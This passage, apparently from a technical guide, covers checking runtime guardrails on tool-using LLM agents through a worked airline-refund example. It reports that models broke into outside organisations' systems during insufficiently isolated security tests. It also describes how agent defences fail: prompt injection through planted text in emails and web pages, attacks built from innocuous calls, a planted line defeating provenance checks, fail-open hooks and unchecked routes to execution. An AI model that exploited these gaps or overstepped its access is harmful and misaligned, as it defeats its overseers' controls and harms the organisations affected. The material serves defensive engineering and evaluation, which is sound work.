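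The benchmark comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The model reads descriptions of simple planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, and has to restate each one as a list of objects, a starting state and a goal. The lower figure is for OpenAI's GPT-4o without extra training for the task. Dantas and colleagues give the higher figure for the best model with such training.

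GPT-4o's translations followed the rules of the language 96.1% of the time, and a planning program could solve 94.4% of them. But about seven in ten translations described a solvable problem that differed from the one in the text. A developer who checked only whether the planner found a solution would have accepted them.

Zuo and colleagues wrote a program to detect the difference. It turns each translation into a graph of objects and facts, adds whatever the goal implies, and checks whether the result matches the graph of the correct answer. This requires a correct answer for every text, which they had. An airline translating its own policy could not use the same check, because it would need to already have the correct translation.

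These percentages are not a reliable estimate of a current model's error rate on an airline policy, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the models of late 2026, and stacking blocks has little in common with handling refunds. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine principal claims as very low in certainty. The distinction between a valid formula and the right one will still matter with newer models, though, because a verification program that receives the wrong formula can report no violations for an unsafe plan. Some systems in the survey ask the user about ambiguous wording, and others split long requirements into parts. Both remedies reduce errors but do not eliminate them.

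### What fixed rules can express

Some hazards have no rule because nobody can write one that a program could enforce. Hong and colleagues estimated how common this is from the policies of three benchmarks. After excluding statements that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour could not fulfil, they had 126 requirements. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 93 of these (74%).

The share was 42 out of 51 for τ²-bench, 17 out of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 out of 57 for the medical records agent. Most of these 93 needed only a simple check, such as comparing a function's arguments with the database. Five, all for the medical records agent, needed rules about the order of events or about where information may flow.

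The remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One of them forbids the airline's agent to offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", and a program cannot reliably determine what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues mention that developers could block compensation until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", and call this a trade-off between cost and remaining risk. It is a poor trade-off, because the gate would still block payment to a customer who writes "I'd like something for the six-hour delay", which is quite an explicit request. Developers can enforce a larger share of the requirements this way, but the resulting rules no longer mean what the policy meant.

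The 74% also rests on the researchers' own judgement, and they had language models generate the medical policy. More importantly, it is a share only of requirements that somebody had already written down. Hong and colleagues first searched 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% gave the agent no such requirements. Another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The researchers considered reconstructing the missing policies from the test cases, but the cases contradicted each other too often. In one benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse a question about a sales lead as a breach of privacy but answer a nearly identical one. A buyer whose vendor cites a benchmark score should therefore ask to see the policy behind it.

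### Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones

The A320's logic failed on a harmless case, a landing that its sensors registered as flight. Guardrails fail this way often enough that developers should deliberately look for such cases, and recordings of ordinary work are an easy place to find them.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this with recordings from two benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the emails or web pages it reads. STAC contains 483 attacks that build up from calls that each look innocent. The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, or changing settings and operating devices. In temporal logic,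 which expresses conditions on the order of events, the first rule reads

$$\square\, \forall a.\, \big(\text{destructive}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\, \text{approved}(a)\big)$$

At all times (□), if an action *a* is destructive, someone must have approved it at some point in the past (♦). This sounds like a rule any company would want.

The rules fired on 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of harmless runs, because people mostly use a banking agent to move money.

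AgentDojo does not record approvals, so the condition after the arrow was never true and the rule only checked whether an action was destructive. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden words would have worked equally well. Before adopting a rule, developers should check that the system records every fact the rule mentions.

They should also check who can write that fact. Kekatos and colleagues made their rules more specific by checking where the details of an action came from, which made harmful runs easier to tell from harmless ones. But a single planted line defeated the simple version of this check on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working once the rule accepted only details tied to the lookup that had produced them. The cancellation gate reads booking times from the database for the same reason.

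*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into gates, applies a similar test to each new rule. It replays recorded runs in which an agent without gates completed its task, and counts how many of the agent's calls the rule would have blocked. In the airline setting, a rule requiring the customer's confirmation before a booking would have blocked five of six booking calls. In telephone support, a rule on payment requests would have blocked 47 of 49 calls. The same condition would have blocked none of the 44 calls to the function that restores a suspended line.

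A high count doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so an agent can succeed without asking for the customer's "yes". Someone has to read the conversations behind the five refused bookings, which takes an hour at most, to find out whether the agent skipped the question or the gate failed to recognise the answer.

A replay can't show how an agent would have reacted to a block, so the 29.3% from AgentDojo is not a share of failed tasks.

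### Outdated data and hazards nobody listed

Developers often guard against a hazard by blocking something that tends to accompany it. For example, an agent may read a record, plan an action, and carry it out after someone else has changed the record. A common safeguard gives each record a version number that increases with every change, and blocks the action if the number has increased since the agent read the record.

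Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the downside of this on sixteen operations, such as deleting files and granting access rights. In one, an agent reads that a saved copy of data has passed its quality checks and prepares to release it. Before the release, another process either adds an audit note to the record or marks the copy as failed. Both changes raise the version number, but only the second makes the release unsafe.

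The researchers ran 1,600 scripted trials of each guard in which the changes were harmless. The version check blocked 80% of the actions, and a stricter guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked all of them. A third guard blocked none. It ignored version numbers and rechecked the facts that made the action safe, such as whether the copy still passed its quality checks. All three guards stopped every unsafe action that the written conditions covered.

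The 80% figure depends on the researchers' mix of cases, in which most of the harmless changes touched the record itself. In a busier simulation, with sixteen processes making changes at random times, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when a tenth of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when seven tenths were. Developers can estimate their own figure if they know what usually changes in their database and why.

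The guard that rechecks the facts looks clearly better than the version check only as long as its written conditions leave nothing out. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that the conditions did not cover, such as a new process starting to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete. This guard let through all five in every trial. The version check stopped three of them, because those three changed the record. A crude rule like the version check can thus protect against hazards that nobody listed. An airline that doubts its list could keep the version check as well, and have it make the agent read the record again instead of refusing the action.

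Zheng and colleagues also removed conditions from the guard to see which hazards would get through. Without the condition on permissions, the guard missed every case in which someone had withdrawn permission in the meantime. Removing the condition on data integrity made no difference, because the check for duplicate actions happened to catch the same cases, but the guard began to miss hazards when the researchers removed both. Developers can test their own rules the same way. If removing a condition changes no test result, either another rule covers the hazard or no test does, and the table of hazards should help them find out which.

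Adding a missing condition to a guard does not always make it safe. The researchers extended the guard to check whether anything still depended on the file. The check worked when the dependency was already on record, but failed in all 100 trials in which another process was adding a dependency just as the deletion began. The deletions became safe only after the researchers made both processes wait for the same lock.

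## Verifying that the tool meets its specification

Once the refunds department has approved the rule, the developers have to show that the gate enforces it on every cancellation. The code that applies the rule is short and fairly easy to check. Most of the work is checking the code that reads the database, the harness that has to call the gate, the other safety tools, and the copy that the airline installs.

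### Testing the rule

The gate for uninsured tickets depends on only four conditions, so the developers can run all 16 combinations. The gate should allow seven and block nine.

These tests skip the step that turns a reservation into four yes-or-no answers, and mistakes are more likely there. Unit tests for this step use records with known answers, especially at the boundaries. If the clock reads 15:00 on 15 May, the gate should allow a ticket booked at 15:00 the day before and block one booked a second earlier. The developers should also try a record with no booking time and one with an unfamiliar flight status, which may reveal gaps in the specification.

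A property test checks a statement that should hold for every input. A program generates thousands of random reservations and looks for one that breaks the statement, so nobody has to work out the right verdict for each. Useful properties for this gate include:

- making a booking older never turns a block into an approval;
- nothing the customer writes changes the verdict;
- the gate leaves the database unchanged;
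- rejecting one call has no effect on the verdict for a later, corrected call.

The last property would probably have exposed the bug in Reddy and colleagues' retail gates, which blocked corrected requests.

### AgentSpec

A gate also needs a place in the harness from which it can stop a call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides one for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. Each rule in its small language has an event, some conditions and a response. In one example, if the agent is about to transfer money (the event) and the recipient isn't a family member (the condition), the response is to ask the user.

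AgentSpec interrupts LangChain's loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. If all of a rule's conditions are true, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider. Evaluating the conditions takes a few milliseconds.

This design is meant to guarantee the response whenever AgentSpec observes the event and the conditions evaluate to true. Wang and colleagues test this guarantee but do not prove it. It doesn't cover events that AgentSpec doesn't monitor, or ensure that the conditions are accurate. Each condition is a Python function written by a person or a language model. One condition looks for untrusted web addresses in the source code of a program that the agent is about to run, but it might miss an address that the program assembles from fragments. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of the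 risky code. They missed some of the rest because a condition recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples.

### VeriGuard

A proof can replace some of these tests. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start with a safety request in plain language. A language model turns it into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and into a list of conditions that the function must satisfy. The system then looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It generates unit tests and revises the function until they pass. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove

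$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

If the preconditions hold before the function *p* runs, the postconditions must hold afterwards. For the cancellation gate, one postcondition could be that the function denies the call whenever its argument "flown" is true. A proof covers every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs tried. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work. The loop ends when a proof succeeds or after a maximum number of rounds, so a buyer should ask whether the proof succeeded.

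The function is guaranteed only to satisfy its conditions. A language model wrote those conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check them by hand. Nagini also can't express every property.

Errors can also enter while the agent is running, when a language model reads the agent's instructions, output and context and fills in the function's arguments. On task 48, where the customer gives a false booking time, the model could copy that time into the argument for the booking's age. Given that argument, the function would correctly return that the ticket qualifies, and the airline would pay the refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that evaluates policies in the proof language Lean, ties each proposed call to trusted evidence before evaluating the policy. This reduces the risk, but developers still have to test the code that gathers the evidence.

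VeriGuard's results don't show how much the proof contributed. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, the attacks succeeded about half the time or more without a defence and never with VeriGuard, for all four language models tested. But they also never succeeded against a simpler guardrail that used a language model to check whether each action complied with the policy. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the success rate reached zero before they added the proof, so there were no successful attacks left for the proof to prevent.

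On a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no mistakes. On a test of rules for web browsing, 95.1% to 97.2% of its verdicts were correct, depending on the model. If the proofs succeeded, the remaining errors came from the conditions or the arguments.

Proofs about single calls establish little about sequences of calls. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of tools that monitor a running agent cover only single steps or short horizons. A gate proved to enforce a limit of \$100 per refund will approve ten \$100 refunds in a row unless its rule accounts for earlier refunds.

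### Bugs in formally verified systems

Proofs have a longer record in other software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers and came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reviewing the code and testing it with lost packets, duplicated packets and disk errors.

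| Location | Bugs | Example | Counterpart in the cancellation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | The server assumes that one read returns a whole request | Code that receives calls and reads reservations |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing forbids carrying out a duplicated request twice | A missing condition in the rule |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success after its prover has crashed | A test program that reports success without running the tests |
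| Proved protocols | 0 | None | The formula for allowing a cancellation |

The researchers searched for more than eight months and looked for mistakes in the protocols. For comparison, they counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of reports for four systems without proofs. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines at the edges of the proved code, so developers of a proved gate should spend most of their testing time on the equivalent code.

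Fonseca and colleagues also tested the verification itself. After they changed seven lines to disable IronFleet's protection against duplicated requests, the program still passed verification, which exposed the gap in the specification. They recommend giving verification tools something false to check that they reject it. A gate's developers can do the same by replacing the gate with one that allows everything and checking that the tests fail.

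### Error rates of classifiers and reviewer models

Suppose that, for insured tickets, the airline uses a reviewer model to judge whether a customer's reason counts as a health reason. This judgment has no formula that the developers could prove or test exhaustively, so they can only collect cases, have people who know the policy label them, and count how often the model disagrees with the labels. They should count disagreements on forbidden calls separately from those on acceptable calls.

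The count is an estimate of the true error rate, so it needs a margin. If the model lets through none of *n* independent forbidden calls, the earlier formula for error-free trials, $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, gives the highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

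By the statistical rule of three, a tool that misses nothing in 300 test cases could still have a true miss rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

If the model does make errors, the developers can calculate a Wilson interval. With an observed error rate $\hat p$ and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

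Suppose the reviewer model lets through 6 of 300 forbidden calls. The observed rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. If the airline had set a limit of 3%, this test would not show that the model meets it, even though the observed rate is lower, because the interval extends above 3%.

Developers should fix the number of cases in advance and allow for some misses. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, they need 299 cases if they allow no misses, 473 if they allow one and 628 if they allow two. A developer who starts with 299, sees a miss and keeps adding cases until the result looks good no longer has 95% confidence in the result.

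The formulas also require independent cases. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 250 hazardous instructions to a robot, such as pouring water onto a laptop, and none led to a hazard. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.2% on the hazard rate. But only 12 rules covered all 250 cases, and one rule about pouring covered 96 of them. If the cases under each rule always have the same outcome, the test amounts to 12 independent cases, and the limit is 22%. The appropriate limit is probably between these two figures. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out between none and 79% of the instructions, depending on the type of hazard, so AgentSpec may have had nothing to stop in many of the cases.

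Repeated runs of the same case can still show whether the model's decision varies. The airline could run each case five times and count the case as a miss if the model lets the call through even once.

The labels also need checking. If two members of the refunds department label the cases separately and disagree on 5% of them, the policy is probably unclear, and an error rate of 1% has no definite meaning. Cases that developers used to improve the model's instructions can't serve as test cases.

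A reviewer model also needs enough context to reach the right verdict. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has its reviewer read the whole conversation before each call that changes something. For example, a booking call may be forbidden until the customer has said "yes". A tool that receives only the call has no record of the customer's answer, so it must wrongly block or wrongly allow some bookings, however good the model is.

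Even a well-estimated error rate applies only to cases like those in the sample. A rate measured on the airline's past conversations doesn't apply to a customer who keeps inventing illnesses until one works. Where people have a reason to cheat, the developers need a separate test in which someone tries to get past the model.

### Getting every call to the tool

Low error rates don't help with calls that never reach the tool. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every access be checked, and agent frameworks do not necessarily provide it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces how LangChain and its companion LangGraph handle a tool call. They look up the function by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. By default, they don't check whether a policy permits those particular values. Developers can attach a callback, which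 the framework runs when certain events occur, but they can't rely on its return value to stop the call. A gate built this way could record a rejection while the call still goes ahead.

A verdict that the agent can ignore causes a similar problem. Miculicich and colleagues tested a version of VeriGuard that only warned the agent and prompted it to make a new plan. On average, 11.9% of attacks succeeded against this version, but almost none succeeded when VeriGuard also blocked the suspicious call.

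Some actions happen inside a tool. For example, an agent may make one tool call to run a script that then deletes a hundred files. *AgentBouncer* (2026) therefore checks system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It uses a fixed profile to decide common cases and a language model to judge the rest. To save time, the model can extend an approval from one file to everything in the same folder. Testers should put a file that the agent should not open in that folder and check whether the tool blocks access to it.

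Developers sometimes exempt calls from checking on purpose. PolicyGuard, for example, skips calls that only read data. This is reasonable if the tool only has to prevent wrongful refunds, but not if the specification also forbids showing one customer another's booking.

The most reliable way to ensure that every action is checked is to remove the agent's ability to act alone. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) keep all credentials that allow changes to the system inside the component that checks proposals, so the agent can only submit proposals. They acknowledge that their guarantee fails if any other route to execution exists. None of the 2,500 unsafe proposals in their test went through, but the test could not have revealed another route because every proposal was sent to the checking component.

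The airline can look for other routes itself. It lists every function and credential that can change a booking or pay out money, then attempts a forbidden refund through each one with the agent's own access rights. It can also compare logs. If *W* is the set of cancellations in the database's log and *A* the set of calls that the gate approved, then

$$W \subseteq A$$

should hold for the agent's cancellations. Any cancellation outside *A* has bypassed the gate.

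The call that runs must also be the one the gate approved. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, from the approved function name and arguments, then hashes the call again just before execution and refuses it if the two hashes differ. This catches a changed argument but not a change in the database, so the gate may still need to lock the record.

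### Crashes and timeouts

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, but the airline wants its refund gate to fail closed, blocking the call when a fault occurs. Developers can test this behavior by disconnecting the database, delaying a response past the time limit, returning a garbled answer and calling a function the gate doesn't recognize.

Such tests are necessary because the harness may not handle a fault the way the gate's programmer expects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach scripts called hooks that run before a tool call. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a hook blocks the call if it exits with code 2, but the call goes ahead after any other error code. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, so a gate written in Python would fail open unless its programmer had caught the error. Later versions of Claude Code have a setting that makes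 a failed hook block the call.

Timeouts matter more for reviewer models because they are slow. When the researchers behind *NOMOS* rebuilt PolicyGuard, its reviewer made simulated conversations take 74% longer on average. If a share *t* of calls time out and the tool fails open, its overall false negative rate is

$$t + (1-t)\beta$$

where β is the false negative rate of the verdicts it does give. With β at 2% and 1% of calls timing out, the overall rate is about 3%. The developers would have missed a third of the errors if they had tested only the model's verdicts.

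Failing closed avoids this, but it stops every cancellation while the database is down. The specification should define what counts as a fault and state what happens to the customer in the meantime, such as a transfer to staff. He and Yu's system denies the action if it can't parse a proposal or complete a check, and records the denial. The strictest version of *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation* also blocks unknown functions and destinations it can't identify.

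### Several safety tools together

Two tools can each meet their specification and still fail when used together. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes an agent with a guard that evaluates outgoing network requests and a sandbox that blocks most of them. If the guard approves a request that the sandbox would block, the harness sends it outside the sandbox. The designers did this deliberately, because the coarse sandbox would otherwise block legitimate traffic.

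When the guard's approval is enough to let a request through, the sandbox no longer backs up the guard. Suppose the guard lets through 5% of harmful requests and the sandbox 10%. If both had to approve and their errors were independent, 0.5% would get through. With only the guard's approval needed, 5% get through. A buyer who multiplied the two rates would expect a tenth as many harmful requests to get through as actually do.

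A tool that returns no decision can also cause ambiguity. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code hook that finishes without reporting a decision has not approved the call, which continues to the normal permission check. Another harness might treat the missing decision as approval. Developers should therefore write down what happens when each tool allows the call, blocks it, returns no decision or crashes. Two tools have 16 combinations of these outcomes, few enough to test them all.

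### The installed copy and later changes

These results apply to the version the developers tested. The airline has to confirm that it installed that version with the same rules, that the gate blocks calls instead of only logging them, and that the clock and time zone are right.

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. This happened because test environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet were connected to it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for verifying the configuration before every evaluation.

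To test the gate, the airline can create a dummy reservation that breaks the rule and have the installed agent try to cancel it. This takes a minute and tests the whole chain, including the connection between the harness and the gate. The airline should also have the agent try to cancel a reservation that qualifies for cancellation, since a gate that blocks everything would pass the first test.

Any later change can invalidate these results, so the developers need regression tests, which repeat the earlier checks after each change. For a fixed rule, they can rerun all the checks within minutes. When they fix a bug, they should add a test that would have caught it.

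A reviewer model can change its behaviour even if nobody edits its instructions, for example when the developers replace the underlying model. *NOMOS* reports that PolicyGuard's quality declined after such a replacement. After a replacement, the developers should rerun the labelled cases and compare the old and new verdicts on each one. If both models let through 6 of 300 forbidden calls, their error rates are the same, but the new model may let through different calls, including one for a very expensive ticket. The developers also need new labelled cases from time to time, because they will gradually adjust the tool to fit the old ones.

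Changes to the agent require the same care as changes to the gate. If the airline adds the ticket-exchange function mentioned earlier, all the old tests will still pass, because none of them calls the new function. The airline has to update its list of routes to a refund before it reruns the tests.

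## Checking that the test environment resembles deployment

Before the developers use a benchmark to measure whether a verified gate helps, they should check how closely the simulated airline resembles the real one.

### Three questions about a benchmark

In an example from NASA, engineers built a model to predict how much current the International Space Station's solar panels would produce while other parts of the station cast shadows on them. The model used a simplified shape of the station and largely ignored light reflected from nearby equipment. The engineers compared its predictions with video and measurements from orbit and found that it represented the station well. Despite the simplifications, this comparison qualifies for level 4, the highest rating for validation.

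The rating depends on how similar the referent is to the real system, how much of the system's operating range the comparisons cover, and how many of the important outputs agree.

For a simulated airline, the closest referent is the log of the airline's own agent. Another airline's log will do if its customers and rules are similar. NASA also accepts a more detailed simulation as a referent if someone has validated it to the same level. Barres and colleagues had no such data when they built τ²-bench, so their simulated airline could reach level 1 at most.

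Logs have their own faults. NASA warns that engineers usually install instruments on a working system to monitor its health, and that the readings may not suit validation. For example, an airline's log may show that the agent refused a refund but not that the customer phoned the next day and got one. A mistake shared by the log and the benchmark is worse, because the two will agree even though both are wrong. This would happen if both identified forbidden cancellations with the faulty date rule from the earlier example, which overlooked flights that had landed the same day.

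The operating range includes unusual conditions as well as ordinary days. NASA's list of scenarios covers emergencies, unexpected input from people, maintenance, and the transitions between such states. For the airline, one example is an evening when a storm grounds 200 flights and the database slows down. A benchmark with a fixed clock and a database that only the agent changes omits such conditions.

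The outputs that matter to the refund gate's developers are forbidden refunds and refunds that reach eligible customers. Both depend on calls that change the database. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, analysed runs of the original τ-bench and found that each additional wrong call of this kind cut the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline setting. At that rate, one wrong call would lower an agent's chance of success from 50% to about 7%. A comparison with real logs should therefore start with these calls, which matter much more here than the agent's tone.

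### Drawing the domain of validation

A validation point is a set of conditions under which the simulation agrees with the referent, and the domain of validation is the region that encloses all such points. NASA draws this region as an area on a chart, which works for quantities like temperature because a model that agrees with measurements at 20 and 40 degrees will probably agree at 30. But the conditions that matter to a guardrail are mostly categories, such as chat or phone call, with no values in between, so a table is more useful.

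As an example with invented numbers, suppose the airline has logs from a period when its agent ran without the gate. For both the simulation and the logs, it calculates the share of refund requests in which the agent makes a forbidden call. Before looking at the data, it decides that the simulation and the logs agree if it can be 95% confident that the two shares differ by no more than five percentage points.

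| Refund requests | Forbidden calls in the simulation | Forbidden calls in the logs | In the domain of validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat; customer gives the right booking time | 18 of 300 (6%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Yes |
| Chat; customer gives a false booking time | 90 of 300 (30%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | No: the rates differ too much |
| Phone call | Not tested | 30 of 300 (10%) | No: the benchmark has no phone calls |
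| Chat; agent uses the new ticket-exchange function | 45 of 300 (15%) | None yet | No: there is nothing to compare with |

If the requests are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between a simulated rate $p_s$ and a logged rate $p_l$ is approximately

$$p_s - p_l \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s} + \frac{p_l(1-p_l)}{n_l}}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of requests. For customers who give the right time, the interval runs from −2 to 4 points, which is inside the limit. For those who give a false time, it runs from 11 to 25. The simulated liars fool the agent two and a half times as often as real ones do, so the benchmark would exaggerate the gate's benefit by about the same factor.

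NASA's minimum requirement is weaker, and asks only that the uncertainty intervals around the simulated and logged results overlap. This is too easy to meet with small samples because their intervals are wide. If the agent made a forbidden call in 2 of 10 simulated requests, the interval would run from 6% to 51% and overlap with a wide range of rates in the logs.

The airline can't assume that its chat results hold for phone calls. Sierra reports that voice agents do worse than text agents even in ideal conditions, and that the gap widens with realistic audio. If the agent mishears a name or an email address, the steps that follow go wrong too. Lying callers need their own row, because their results can't be inferred from those for honest callers and lying chat users. Each output also needs its own column, because the simulation may predict forbidden calls accurately and still misjudge how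 many customers give up after a refusal.

The airline could adjust its simulated liars until they match the logs. NASA calls this calibration and suggests setting some data aside to check the adjusted model, which may fit only the cases used to adjust it. A gate can also fit its test cases too closely. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the policy but tested them on the same tasks throughout, and they acknowledge that new tasks would make a cleaner test.

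The airline may still use results from outside the domain if it attaches a warning. NASA requires such a warning to state which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences might be. The airline's warning could state that the benchmark contains no phone calls, that a fifth of logged refund requests come by phone, and that misheard details could lead to more forbidden refunds.

### Five conditions for testing a gate

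A benchmark can resemble an airline closely and still reveal nothing about a gate, for instance because the agent never attempts anything the gate would block. Reddy and colleagues set out five conditions that a benchmark must meet:

- The agent's calls have arguments that a program can read.
- The functions carry out forbidden calls without raising an error.
- A program can decide from the call and the database whether the policy allows the call.
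- The evaluator checks the final state, so it notices errors that raised no alarm.
- The tasks actually lead agents to break the policy.

The airline tasks in τ²-bench meet all five conditions. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark that did and found none. The retail tasks in τ²-bench fail because their functions already reject forbidden calls. Bad calls in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard also mostly return errors, and a simple gate blocked nothing in 200 tests. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, comes closer. Its functions are permissive, but its requests are so cooperative that only one of five trial rules blocked any calls.

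These conditions are specific to gates. A benchmark for a reviewer model needs reliable human labels instead of rules that a program can decide.

The last condition conflicts with realism because tasks likely to elicit violations are rarer in ordinary traffic. On eight tasks chosen for their many violations, Reddy and colleagues' gates appeared to add 30 percentage points to the success rate, compared with 12.4 on all 50. Even the full 50 probably include a larger share of such tasks than an airline's ordinary traffic. A team can use these tasks to test whether a gate works, but it needs logs of ordinary traffic to estimate how often the gate will matter.

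### Wrong answer keys and simulated customers

Some differences between a benchmark and reality come from mistakes in the benchmark. NASA recommends finding such mistakes before comparing a simulation with a referent. Otherwise, developers may blame the design for a coding error, or accept a simulation that matches the data only by luck.

Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists known mistakes in the original τ-bench, including wrong passenger details, ambiguous descriptions, tasks that were impossible because they referred to past dates, and answer keys with cancellations the policy forbids. If a gate correctly blocks one of these cancellations, the final database differs from the key and the task counts as a failure, while an agent that breaks the policy gets full marks. In a benchmark of 50 tasks, each such key lowers the gate's score by two percentage points.

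Princeton's cleaned version keeps only the 26 sound tasks, whereas Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set of all 50. Correcting flawed tasks takes more work than dropping them but preserves more of the operating range, since they may include the only ones about an unusual kind of ticket. Whoever corrects the tasks should finish before seeing the gate's results, or they will look hardest for mistakes in the tasks where the gate did badly.

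Tests of single actions need a label for each action. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes one way to check such labels. Three people independently labelled 2,264 actions of agents that operate a computer, and the majority settled any disagreement. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. They obtained 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is high enough to rule out careless labelling. Labellers who share a wrong idea of the policy would get the same score, however, so the refunds department should still look through a sample.

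Simulated customers cause errors that are harder to find. Barres and colleagues' annotators caught the ones that departed from their script, but a gate also leads to refusals that the script may not cover. The simulated customer then has to improvise, and may not do what a real one might, such as hang up, call back and tell a different story. Reddy and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer both with and without the gates. This keeps the comparison fair, but the results depend on how one model simulates passengers.

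### How the benchmark scores a blocked call

A benchmark's scoring code can also score runs wrongly after a gate is added, because it was written for agents without one. τ²-bench's evaluator scores a run by replaying the agent's recorded calls on a fresh copy of the database, with no gate. If the gate blocks a forbidden cancellation during the run, the booking stays unchanged, but the call is still in the record. The replay then cancels the booking, and the evaluator can mark the run as a failure.

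Reddy and colleagues fixed this by removing rejected calls from the record before replaying it. Without the fix, they would have blamed the gates for damage that happened only during scoring. Developers who copy the fix should also keep the full record, since it shows how often the agent attempted something forbidden.

A gate that blocks every change to the database is a good test of the scoring code. Every task that requires a change should fail. If one passes, the scoring code or the answer key is wrong. With a gate that allows everything, the scores should match those of the agent without a gate, apart from variation between runs.

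### Text checks and sandbox harm

Evaluators that read only the agent's text have a more basic problem. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 600 invented attacks in two environments, using five models with four versions of the safety instructions each, for 12,000 combinations. In one environment, the model only wrote a reply, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the reply went along with the attacker. In the other, the model could use functions in a sandbox, and a program checked whether the model had caused harm there, for example to files, emails or a database.

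| Result of the text check | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 56 | 1,778 | 3.1% |
| Passed | 291 | 9,875 | 2.9% |

Of the 347 cases with sandbox harm, 291 (83.9%) had passed the text check. Tian and colleagues point out that the two results come from separate runs with different prompts and functions, so the judge may have been right about every reply it read. The more informative shares in the last column show that harm was almost equally common whether or not the model had failed the text check. Across all models and instructions, the text check was therefore nearly useless for predicting which cases would end in sandbox harm.

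The test environment affects which safety tool a developer would choose. In the text checks, the models failed 14.8% of the time with a short safety reminder and 9.1% with a longer set of layered instructions. In the sandbox, the total number of cases that led to harm was the same for both versions, at 76 of 3,000 each.

The judge's verdicts also need careful reading. Tian and colleagues examined all 1,834 replies that failed the text check and found evidence of harm, such as a disclosed secret, in 959 of them. Most of the others only agreed with the attacker. Counting all 1,834 as successful attacks would nearly double the number. Developers should use a program instead of a judge to check the final state where they can. If they need a judge, they should have people label a sample of runs with and without the guardrail, because a message that the guardrail inserts might sway the verdict.

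Tian and colleagues invented the attacks and gave each of the six kinds an equal share of the benchmark, whatever its share in practice. Without added safety instructions, the models failed 28% of the text checks overall, but 54.4% for each of the two kinds that target the agent's memory or protected information and about 15% on average for the other four. A company that faces mainly those four should expect a failure rate closer to 15%. Tian and colleagues present their numbers as comparisons between models, not as rates of real incidents. Results on a fixed set of attacks also may not hold against attackers who adapt to the tool.

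### Whole runs, single steps and live runs

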